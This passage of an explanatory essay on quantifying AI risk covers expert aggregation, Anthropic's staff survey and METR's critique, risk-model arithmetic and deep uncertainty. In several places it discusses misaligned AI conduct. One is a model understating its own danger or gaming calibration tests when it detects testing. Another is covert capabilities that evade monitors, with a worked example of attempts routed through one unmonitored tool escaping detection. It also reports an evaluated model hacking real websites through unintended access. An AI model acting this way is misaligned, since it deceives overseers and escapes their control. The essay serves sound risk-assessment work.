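The alternative is to average the log-odds. The odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that, here about −2.2, −6.9 and −11.5. Their average is −6.9, which converts back to a probability of about 0.10%. The two methods give answers that differ by a factor of more than 30, and they respond to different experts:

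| Change in the answers | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 0.10% |
| Highest answer rises from 10% to 20% | 6.7% | 0.14% |
| Lowest answer falls from 0.001% to 0.00001% | 3.4% | 0.02% |

Averaging probabilities makes sense if one of the three experts has the right model of the risk and nobody knows which. The risk then has a one in three chance of being 10%, which alone adds more than 3 percentage points to the average. Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments works the same way. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if all three are estimating the same thing from the same evidence, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

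Experts on AI catastrophe disagree mostly about which model of the risk is right, which is a reason to average their probabilities. One very high answer can keep the average high even if the other answers are low, so a developer can publish the individual answers alongside the average. Readers can then see whether an average of 3.4% comes from three similar answers or from one high answer and two low ones.

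The choice of averaging method matters less when the answers are close. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, measured by the growth of effective compute. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Averaging the two probabilities gives 14%, and averaging the log-odds gives about 13%.

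Averaging experts' ranges can also hide their disagreement. Suppose one engineer expects 10 to 20 deletions in 1,000 sessions and another expects 80 to 90. Averaging the lower bounds and the upper bounds, as the reef study did, gives 45 to 55, which neither engineer believes. Cooke's method averages the experts' whole probability distributions, which would give a range from roughly 10 to 90. That range is less useful for planning, but it shows that the engineers disagree.

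### Anthropic's survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic used none of these procedures when it surveyed its staff about Claude Opus 4.6. It wanted to know whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, which is a threshold in its safety policy. The survey asked whether better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act) could make the model a "drop-in replacement" for such a researcher within three months.

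In previous surveys, Anthropic focused on the employees who used its models most. This time it deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure teams. Anthropic explained in the system card, the technical document that accompanied the model, that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate. But it also acknowledged that people with little experience of a model have trouble judging what it can do.

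Eleven of the sixteen first said that a replacement was unlikely within three months. Three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Some of these five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as that the model probably could not handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic summarized the result in the system card by writing that "0 of 16 participants" believed the model could become such a replacement, and cited the finding in its February risk report to support rating the risk "very low".

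One of the five did not directly answer the question after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It thought an accurate summary would have said that one participant did not directly answer and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

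The more serious problem was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who thought the chance was 40%, 5% or 0.1% would all have had to choose it. Even if all sixteen had chosen it immediately, their answers would have been compatible with any probability from zero to just under 50%. METR proposed adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage.

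The format in which people answer can affect the number they give. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people answered in percent, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X". A developer that cares about very small probabilities should therefore try more than one format and report any difference.

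METR also criticised the survey's framing. The title referred to ASL-4, Anthropic's name for a stricter level of safeguards, and the introduction described the survey as a main input to deciding whether the model required those safeguards. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording could lead employees to understate the model's abilities.

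Following up with confused respondents is sensible, and in the reef study discussion caught the mistaken prediction of 60 starfish. But everyone in that study saw the other answers and could revise their own in private, whereas Anthropic contacted only the employees whose answers implied higher risk. If one of the eleven who said "unlikely" had been thinking of a harder threshold, Anthropic would not have found out. METR added that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

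The sample was also small. If the sixteen respondents were a random sample of a much larger staff, five positive answers would give a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 59% for the share of staff who would initially answer that way. Surveying more people would narrow that interval but would not give the probability that the model can replace a researcher, because colleagues share much of the same information and can all make the same mistake.

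METR classed the framing, the follow-up and the sample size as minor issues, and the lack of finer answer options as a significant one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, was harsher. He did not expect the model to be dangerous, but he called the evidence flimsy and pointed to the potential for groupthink and professional pressure.

Anthropic wrote that ruling out the threshold was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and that it was in a "gray zone". As a precaution, it prepared the sabotage risk report that its policy required for any model that crossed the threshold. That was a reasonable response to weak evidence. The later summary that no participant believed the model met the threshold made the evidence look stronger than it was.

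### How accurately people judge AI's effect on their own work

METR gave another significant reason to doubt the survey. Based on its own earlier experiment, it did not believe that people are well calibrated about how AI affects their work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task. The tasks took about two hours on average, and when the programmers used AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

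Before starting, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts were further off, even though they had detailed information about the study. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

The measured times also came from the programmers' own reports of how long each task took, so they misjudged the overall effect even though they had supplied the data that revealed it. A company that wants to know how much AI speeds up its staff should assign AI use at random, collect times for individual tasks and calculate the difference, instead of asking staff for a general impression.

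The slowdown was specific to early-2025 tools and to experts working on large projects they knew well. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

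METR (2026) considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One wrote that they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some of the same people. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long they had spent on each task. METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

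This makes it hard to interpret the productivity figures from Anthropic's survey, where the median estimated gain was 100% and the mean was 152%. The first trial shows that such impressions can even have the wrong sign. But Anthropic cannot use the trial's result to correct its survey figures, because the tools, the people and the work had all changed.

The choice of what to ask about also matters. A researcher might spend an hour using AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a week by hand. That saves her a lot of time, but if she would never have spent a week on it, the gain in value may be small. In a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, METR (2026) therefore asked how much more value people created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.4 to 2 times, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly.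 The question about value is more relevant to the pace of AI research, but the answers are still self-reports.

### Language models as substitute experts

Few people know enough about both AI and, say, the economics of cybercrime to estimate how one will affect the other. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask experts for a most likely value and an interval, using a process based on the IDEA protocol, and feed the answers into models of cyberattacks. They also explore using language models as estimators, after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts.

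That comparison tests whether the models agree with people, not whether either group is right. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that too little data exists on actual harm from AI to validate such risk models easily. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that well-calibrated estimates are difficult to obtain from human experts. In METR's first productivity trial, a language model that perfectly matched the machine-learning experts would have passed a test of agreement, but its prediction of a 38% reduction in time would have missed the measured result by 57 percentage points.

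Questions with known answers, as in Cooke's method, would be a better test. Language models suit this test because a developer can ask a model thousands of questions, while a human expert might answer only 10 or 15. The questions must concern facts that became public after the model's training data ended, because otherwise the model may have memorized the answers. Developers should also not treat repeated runs of one model as separate experts, because if the model systematically underestimates a risk, the average of 100 runs will underestimate it too.

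Developers face another problem if they ask their own model how dangerous it is, because a misaligned model may have a reason to give a low number. If the model can tell that it is being tested, it may do well on the calibration questions and still understate its own danger.

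## Combining uncertain steps into an overall estimate

Experts can often judge the separate steps leading to a catastrophe better than the catastrophe as a whole. A risk model links these steps in a chain and assigns a probability or a size to each one. The analyst then has to combine the ranges for these estimates into one overall range. Its width depends heavily on whether the estimates are likely to be wrong together.

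### The structure of Anthropic's August 2026 estimate

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic treated misalignment risk as the sum of three parts. The first is harm through the report's eight listed pathways from misalignment that arises unintentionally in training. The second is harm through unlisted pathways, and the third is harm from misalignment that a person or another model introduced deliberately.

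Anthropic divided the first part again, into three kinds of misalignment. "Known" misalignment is the kind it has reason to think exists. "Pervasive" misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so it ought to show up in training or testing. "Context-dependent" misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, the risk is a product:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unmitigated

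Anthropic rated most of these factors in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

The "high" in the first row is based on examples Anthropic has seen. The "low" next to it is a judgement that those examples, though concerning, were not catastrophic. The "very low" in the second row is based on the record of earlier models, experiments that deliberately trained models to misbehave, the details of the training process and the alignment assessment. Most of this evidence is the absence of observed severe misalignment, which is weak evidence if a model can hide it. Anthropic therefore began with the claim that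 its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving signs. It acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

The estimate of the unmitigated share combines Anthropic's tests of how often its monitors flag bad behaviour with a judgement about whether staff would then act in time. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a second stage of filtering cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also lost most of the true detections.

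For many of the threats inside the company, Anthropic argued that a misaligned model would probably have to try several times, that monitors would see many of the attempts and detect at least one, and that staff would then stop the harm. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, and a monitor reads a quarter of them and spots half of those it reads. Each attempt then has a 12.5% chance of being caught. If the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.875^10, or about 74%. But if the model makes all ten through the same tool, and there is a one in four chance that the monitor covers that tool, the chance of catching any of them is only about 25%.

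Anthropic's record is some reason for caution about detection. As thezvi points out, the company ran an evaluation in which a model had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, including three incidents in which it hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed this only during a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

An overall risk estimate also cannot be lower than the estimate for its largest part. Based on its arguments, Anthropic judged the risk through its eight pathways to be very low, but it rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low". As thezvi notes, the overall rating therefore could not be below "low". Anthropic did choose "low", but it gave recent security incidents as the reason and thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

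### Multiplying three uncertain factors

Suppose the company with the coding agent worries that its next version will have a fault that wipes customers' backups. Its staff estimate that there is a 1% chance of the fault, that it would cause losses of $100 million a year without safeguards, and that safeguards would fail to prevent 10% of those losses. Multiplying these three figures gives an expected loss of $100,000 a year.

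The staff's 90% ranges are 0.32% to 3.2% for the chance, $32 million to $320 million for the loss, and 3.2% to 32% for the share, so each range spans a factor of 10. Suppose each quantity is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. Its true value is then equally likely to be more than three times its central estimate or less than a third of it.

The obvious way to get an overall range is to multiply the three lower ends and then the three upper ends. This gives about $3,200 to $3.2 million, a span of 1,000. But if the factors are independent, a high value for one will often meet a low value for another, and it would be unusual for all three to be near their upper ends. The spans combine through the squares of their logarithms. The base-10 logarithm of each span is 1, so:

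span of the product = 10^√(1² + 1² + 1²) = 10^1.73 ≈ 54

The 90% range is then $13,600 to $735,000. The chance of exceeding the $3.2 million from the simple method is about one in 450.

If the factors are fully dependent, so that all three are high or low together, the simple method is right and the span is 1,000. If they are partly dependent, with the same correlation r between the logarithms of each pair of factors, the span is 10^√(3 + 6r).

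| Correlation | 90% range for the yearly loss | Span | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $13,600 to $735,000 | 54 | $100,000 | $210,000 |
| 0.5 | $6,000 to $1.7 million | 280 | $100,000 | $430,000 |
| 1 | $3,200 to $3.2 million | 1,000 | $100,000 | $910,000 |

The median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below, is the same in every row. The mean is higher because it counts rare, very large values in proportion to their size. It is about twice the median if the factors are independent and about nine times the median if they are fully dependent. If the company's limit were an expected loss of $150,000 a year, the same beliefs would put it under the limit using the median and over the limit using the mean.

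The mean is the right summary for a decision that depends on expected harm. Means can also be added across kinds of misalignment, as Anthropic's structure requires, while the median of a sum is generally not the sum of the medians. The median is a better guide to what a typical expert would call the central estimate. A developer that publishes only a "best estimate" should say whether it is a mean or a median.

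Most real models have no simple formula for the range, because some factors are not lognormal and a probability cannot exceed one. Analysts use Monte Carlo simulation instead. A computer draws one value for each factor, multiplies them and records the product, then repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. The analyst sorts the results, and the values 5% and 95% of the way up the list are the ends of the 90% range. The analyst must still decide whether the factors depend on one another, because a program that draws each factor separately treats them as independent, even if the analyst did not intend that.

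### When the same mistake affects several steps

An analyst can multiply the probabilities of dependent steps if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Wisakanto and colleagues, whose framework Murray and colleagues describe, multiply the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability of misuse given that it exists, and the probability of harm given that misuse. Using unconditional probabilities instead can make the total badly wrong. Six steps at 50% each give a total of 1.6%, but if each step after the first has an 80% chance once the earlier steps have happened, the total is 16%.

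Even when figures are conditional, one wrong assumption by the analyst can make several of them too low. Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities could have this effect if it is wrong. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of having such capabilities. Suppose also that if it does not have them, the chance of severe misalignment is 0.1% and safeguards fail to prevent 10% of the harm. If it does have them, the chance of severe misalignment is 5% and safeguards fail to prevent 80% of the harm.

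An analyst who averages each factor first gets a 0.345% chance of misalignment and an unmitigated share of 13.5%, which multiply to about 0.047%. The correct method is to multiply within each case and then average:

0.95 × 0.1% × 10% + 0.05 × 5% × 80% ≈ 0.21%

The correct figure is 4.5 times as high, and about 95% of it comes from the case in which the model can hide. The unlikely case accounts for most of the risk, as it did in the calculation of the chance that a whole argument fails. A simulation can handle this by first drawing whether the model has covert capabilities, then drawing the other factors from ranges that fit that result.

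Whether a mitigation works can also depend on how harmful the incident is. Suppose the coding agent makes ten destructive changes. Nine would cost $1 million each and the tenth would cost $100 million. Monitoring stops the first nine and misses the tenth, so it stops 90% of the changes but only about 8% of the harm. If the company enters 10% as the unmitigated share, its model gives a remaining loss of $10.9 million, when the actual loss is $100 million. The share in Anthropic's formula therefore has to be a share of harm, which is harder to measure than a share of incidents.

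Dependence can also narrow a range. If larger acts of sabotage are easier to notice, high values for harm will tend to go with low values for the unmitigated share. In the backup example, the overall range would span only 10 if those two factors offset each other exactly.

### The 2025 models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

The most detailed published attempt to combine uncertain steps into an overall estimate of an AI risk concerns cybercrime, where analysts at least have data on past attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) presents nine risk models, each for a different type of attack. Each model estimates yearly economic damage from four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. To estimate the probability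 of success, the researchers broke each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

The researchers first estimated a baseline for attacks with little or no use of AI, drawing on threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill. The result maps test scores to damage, so an analyst can update the estimate when a better model appears. This mapping is mostly expert judgement, since nobody has observed how crime changes with a benchmark score.

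Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the nine models in two rounds, with a discussion in between. To produce estimates on a larger scale, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

They ran a separate simulation for each expert and then pooled the results. Pooling last preserves the links between each expert's answers. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles all four factors and another thinks it changes none. The first expects 16 times the damage and the second expects no change, so the average is 8.5 times. Averaging their answers factor by factor would instead give 1.5 for each factor, or only about 5 times the damage overall (1.5^4).

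The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This is partly because a 30% chance of success can rise to at most 100%, while the number of attackers could grow a hundredfold. The experts also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable models.

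The experts varied greatly in how confident they were in assessing their own uncertainty, which is a problem for the pooled range. If people knew the limits of their knowledge, those whose answers were far from the group's would tend to give wider intervals. When an outlier gives a narrow interval, pooling gives it the same weight as any other, and it can shift the mean substantially.

The simulated experts agreed closely with the humans on probabilities but often gave much lower estimates for quantities, so their estimate of total risk was lower. They also gave narrower ranges, especially for more capable AI. An overall estimate can therefore look more certain simply because language models supplied the inputs.

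In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time raised the expected damage above the baseline. The estimates were significantly higher still for a hypothetical AI that could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. No single factor drove the increase across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help either skilled or unskilled attackers more. Murray and colleagues recommended against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts could say precisely which ones they disputed.

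### From a worst case to a family of curves

Not every decision needs a full simulation. In *Uncertainties in Risk Analysis* (1996), the Stanford engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell described six levels of treatment, numbered from zero to five. Applied to the fault that wipes backups, they look like this:

| Level | What the analyst provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A list of hazards | The agent might wipe backups |
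| 1 | The worst case | Every customer loses everything |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | A loss that staff think very unlikely to be exceeded |
| 3 | A best estimate | $100,000 a year |
| 4 | One risk curve | The probability of exceeding each size of loss |
| 5 | A family of risk curves | A separate curve for each plausible set of assumptions |

Level 0 is enough if the company can fix the fault cheaply, because it would do so whatever the probability. A worst case helps only if the company could tolerate it, and someone can usually imagine a worse one. Multiplying several plausible upper bounds together can mislead. In the three-factor example, the factors were independent and each bound had a one in 20 chance of being exceeded, but their product had only a one in 450 chance. An analyst who multiplies upper bounds for one risk but not for another cannot compare the two. A best estimate can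 mislead in the opposite direction by leaving out rare but very large losses.

The difference between one curve and several is easiest to see over time. Suppose the company puts the chance of a disaster next year at 10%. This might mean that every year carries a separate 10% chance, or that there is a 10% chance the agent has a fault that causes a disaster every year and a 90% chance it has no fault. The curve for next year is the same in both cases. Over ten years, if nobody fixes the fault, the chance of at least one disaster is 65% in the first case and 10% in the second. In the second case, though, a faulty agent would cause ten disasters.

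A family of curves shows both this difference and disagreement between experts. The cyber models produce a separate distribution for each expert. Publishing these side by side would be a level 5 analysis, while pooling them into one gives a level 4 result. Anthropic's verbal ratings are closest to level 3, since each describes a central judgement without a distribution around it. When uncertainty about a risk comes mostly from lack of knowledge, readers would learn considerably more from a few curves labelled with their assumptions.

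### Putting probabilities on a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. It starts from a main claim, such as "this model cannot give significant help to cyberattackers", and divides it into smaller claims until each rests directly on evidence. Assessors can assign a probability to each smaller claim and combine these probabilities into a level of confidence in the main claim.

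Murray and colleagues note that high confidence in the main claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim below it, and that simple ways of combining confidence in those claims often assume independence without good reason. Suppose the main claim needs ten smaller claims to be true, and assessors are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, confidence in the main claim is only about 60%, and raising it to 95% would take about 99.5% confidence in each of the ten. Without assuming independence, it could be anywhere from 50%, if no two of the claims can be false at once, to 95%, if a single mistake would make all ten false together.

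When several arguments support the same claim, dependence between them weakens their combined support. Anthropic gave four arguments that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, though each alone supported only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If each argument alone would cut the odds of such misalignment to a fifth, four independent arguments would cut them to 1/625 of what they were. But if all four work only when a model cannot hide its behaviour, they are close to being one argument, and the odds may fall to little less than a fifth. Anthropic's arguments overlap somewhat, because the record of earlier models and the alignment assessment both depend on misalignment being visible.

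Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried the exercise in *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), using an argument that a model lacked the ability to assist with cyber misuse. They found it hard to put numbers on their confidence, but producing the estimates helped them improve the safety case. Estimating helps because a developer can't assign a probability to "monitoring will catch sabotage" without first deciding which actions count as sabotage, how soon the monitor has to catch them and what share it may miss. The paper also proposes a way for developers to decide which possible flaws in an argument to investigate first.

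### False precision and the weakest input

One objection to this approach is that it presents guesses as calculations. thezvi calls Anthropic's three-factor formula an accounting identity, which is true by definition but does not help anyone who cannot measure the factors. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of the argument, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. According to the contents list of thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the reviewers questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

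The objection is right about the final number, because multiplying three guesses produces another guess, and reporting it to three digits would be misleading. A model can also leave out whole pathways, and then even a well-founded range covers only part of the risk. Anthropic judged its eight pathways sufficient, but thezvi replied that showing how a company has dealt with eight risks it anticipated is weak evidence about a ninth.

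Someone who gives only an overall figure is making the same guesses about each step without showing them. Murray and colleagues argue that numbers also make a model easier to correct. If it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show no rise, analysts know to review it, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to refute.

The model also shows where more evidence would help most. Suppose the company revises its three ranges to span factors of 3, 10 and 100. If the three quantities are independent, the overall range spans a factor of about 193. Removing all uncertainty about the first quantity would reduce that only to 172, while narrowing the third range from a factor of 100 to 10 would reduce it to 31. An analyst who had estimated only the total could not know this, and might spend the testing budget on the first quantity because it was the easiest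 to measure.

Of the inputs to Anthropic's estimate, the claim about covert capabilities probably needs evidence the most. Measuring the monitors' detection rates more precisely would do little to narrow the overall range if those rates come from models that were not trying to hide or were unable to.

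## When a single probability claims too much

The risk models in the previous section need a probability or a size for every step. Some analysts think nobody knows enough to supply these numbers for an unprecedented risk. They call this deep uncertainty, which means that analysts cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the possible outcomes.

### Knight's distinction and Ellsberg's urn

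In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. A gambler at a fair roulette table faces risk, because she knows the probability of every result. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) summarises Knight's idea of uncertainty as a situation in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them.

Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 why the distinction between known and unknown odds matters for decisions. He imagined an urn holding 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. A player first chooses whether a red or a black ball will win her $100. She then chooses between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" for the same prize. Many people pick red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second, because they know the exact odds of those two bets.

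No single probability for black fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that black's probability is below one third. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that it is above one third, since yellow wins in both bets.

Some decision theorists call this pattern a mistake. They say a player with no reason to expect more black balls than yellow should give each colour a probability of one third and not care which bet she gets. Others think it is reasonable to prefer known odds. Either way, a reader who sees only a probability cannot tell how much evidence supports it. The coding agent's 1% deletion rate comes from 1,000 test sessions, while a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe might be one person's guess.

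### The dispute over AI extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is justified, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

Induction relies on past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's accidents from the records of similar drivers, and its estimate might vary by 20% depending on which records it uses. For AI, forecasters have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these cases helps anyone judge whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

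Deduction relies on a trusted theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would darken the sky enough to ruin agriculture. Forecasters have no comparable theory of how technology and governance will develop.

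That leaves subjective estimates, which vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, with a median of 3%. The middle half of superforecasters' estimates ran from almost zero to 1%, with a median of 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another and were offered money for succeeding, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good forecasting record on ordinary questions would not show who is right about an event this rare.

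They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting.

A reader commenting below the essay adds that it is unclear what forecasters who give such a probability assume about human efforts to prevent the disaster. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike on the assumption that nobody tries to divert it. AI forecasts have no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. Two forecasters who both say 5% may therefore assume very different safeguards.

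Narayanan and Kapoor limit their objection to public policy, where governments must justify costly restrictions to people who disagree. They accept that forecasts may help companies make private decisions. They also largely accept the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* for giving probabilities to events that do not repeat, such as a landing on Mars before 2050. They object that the existing AI estimates are poorly supported.

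A company's decisions can imply a range for a probability even when nobody has stated one, but they don't imply a single number. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and would prevent a catastrophe that costs $1 billion. A company that weighs losses by their probability should buy the safeguard if the yearly chance of the catastrophe is above 0.1%. If it declines, it is acting as though the chance were lower, but the decision doesn't show how much lower. Even this inference fails for people who choose as Ellsberg's players do, because they are not acting on any single probability.

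Another reply is that avoiding numbers only hides the guess. An official who calls a risk "serious, but not serious enough for regulation" has judged its likelihood in a way nobody else can check. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that numbers do not guarantee understanding either. For example, Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling her own estimate of 15% techno-optimistic.

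Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. The strongest objection to their essay came from another reader, who argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident of that claim either. The essay leaves aside most reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, on the grounds that those who want to restrict freedom must justify their estimates. That principle concerns who has to argue for a policy and doesn't reduce the risk. A developer that wants to release a model proposes to expose other people to a risk, so the same principle would require the developer to justify a low estimate.

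The essay makes a good case that nobody has established a figure such as 3%. But the tournament still shows how far informed people disagree, and an analyst can try to keep that disagreement in the estimate.

### Sets of probabilities

One way to do this is to use many probabilities at once, which statisticians call imprecise probabilities. The analyst keeps every starting opinion she considers reasonable, updates each on the same evidence, and reports the lowest and highest resulting probabilities. Conservative Bayesian inference, described earlier for clean test results, is one such method.

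A common version for counts works as follows. Each starting opinion is a guess at the failure rate, anywhere from 0% to 100%, and carries as much weight as two test sessions. After x failures in n sessions, the most optimistic and most pessimistic opinions give these probabilities that the next session will fail:

lower = x/(n + 2)

upper = (x + 2)/(n + 2)

The uniform prior used earlier belongs to this set. Its starting guess is 50%, and its answer is always halfway between the two.

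| Evidence | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten deletions in 1,000 sessions | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| No deletions in 10,000 sessions | 0% | 0.02% |
| No catastrophe in three years | 0% | 40% |
| No relevant record | 0% | 100% |

The choice of starting opinion hardly matters with 1,000 sessions, but with three years of history it matters more than the evidence. An analyst with a uniform prior would put next year's chance of catastrophe at 20%, with a 95% credible interval for the yearly rate from 0% to about 53%. That interval describes her uncertainty about the rate, given her prior. Unlike the interval, the set shows that other starting opinions would have changed her 20% to anything from 0% to 40%. But it gives no probability that the true rate lies in that range.

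Sets of probabilities can also explain the popular choices with Ellsberg's urn, where the probability of black can be anything from zero to two thirds. If a player judges every bet by its lowest expected payout, red is worth about $33 and black nothing, while "black or yellow" is worth about $67 and "red or yellow" about $33. She therefore chooses red over black, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow".

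But a range from 0% to 40% does not help the company decide on the $1 million safeguard, because the break-even point of 0.1% lies inside the range. Assuming the worst case would justify the safeguard, but it would also justify spending up to $400 million a year. The analyst can instead reject every starting guess above 10%, which lowers the top of the range from 40% to 4%. However, the range still includes 0.1%, and she has narrowed it without learning anything new about catastrophes.

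The analyst has to exclude some opinions from the set she considers, and she should publish her reasons for doing so. Someone who is certain from the start that the deletion rate is 1% will still say 1% after a million sessions without a deletion. If the set includes an equally fixed opinion for every possible rate, it will never narrow, however much testing the company does.

### Belief and plausibility

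Another method separates the evidence for an outcome from the evidence against it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains it with a six-sided die. An observer has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three.

*Belief* in a star is the share of sides that definitely have one, or 1/6. *Plausibility* is the share that could have one, or 4/6, since only the two blank sides are ruled out. The gap of 3/6 between them is her ignorance about the three sides she has not seen. If asked for a probability, she might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. That answer assumes the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. Someone who gives each hidden side an even chance of a star would say 5/12.

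Lohn writes such a judgement as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. For the die, these are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He turns them into a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two.

The same probability can represent very different states of knowledge. An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], claiming complete knowledge of the odds, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], admitting that she has almost no evidence either way. The plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second. A credible interval does not make this distinction, because it divides all of the probability among the possible values.

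The method can also help to show what people disagree about. In one study, sceptics put the chance of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could in principle have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. The sceptics would hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], so they would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they do not know. The researchers did not ask about ignorance, so we cannot tell whether this was the case, but Lohn writes that the groups' stated reasons suggest they did differ in belief.

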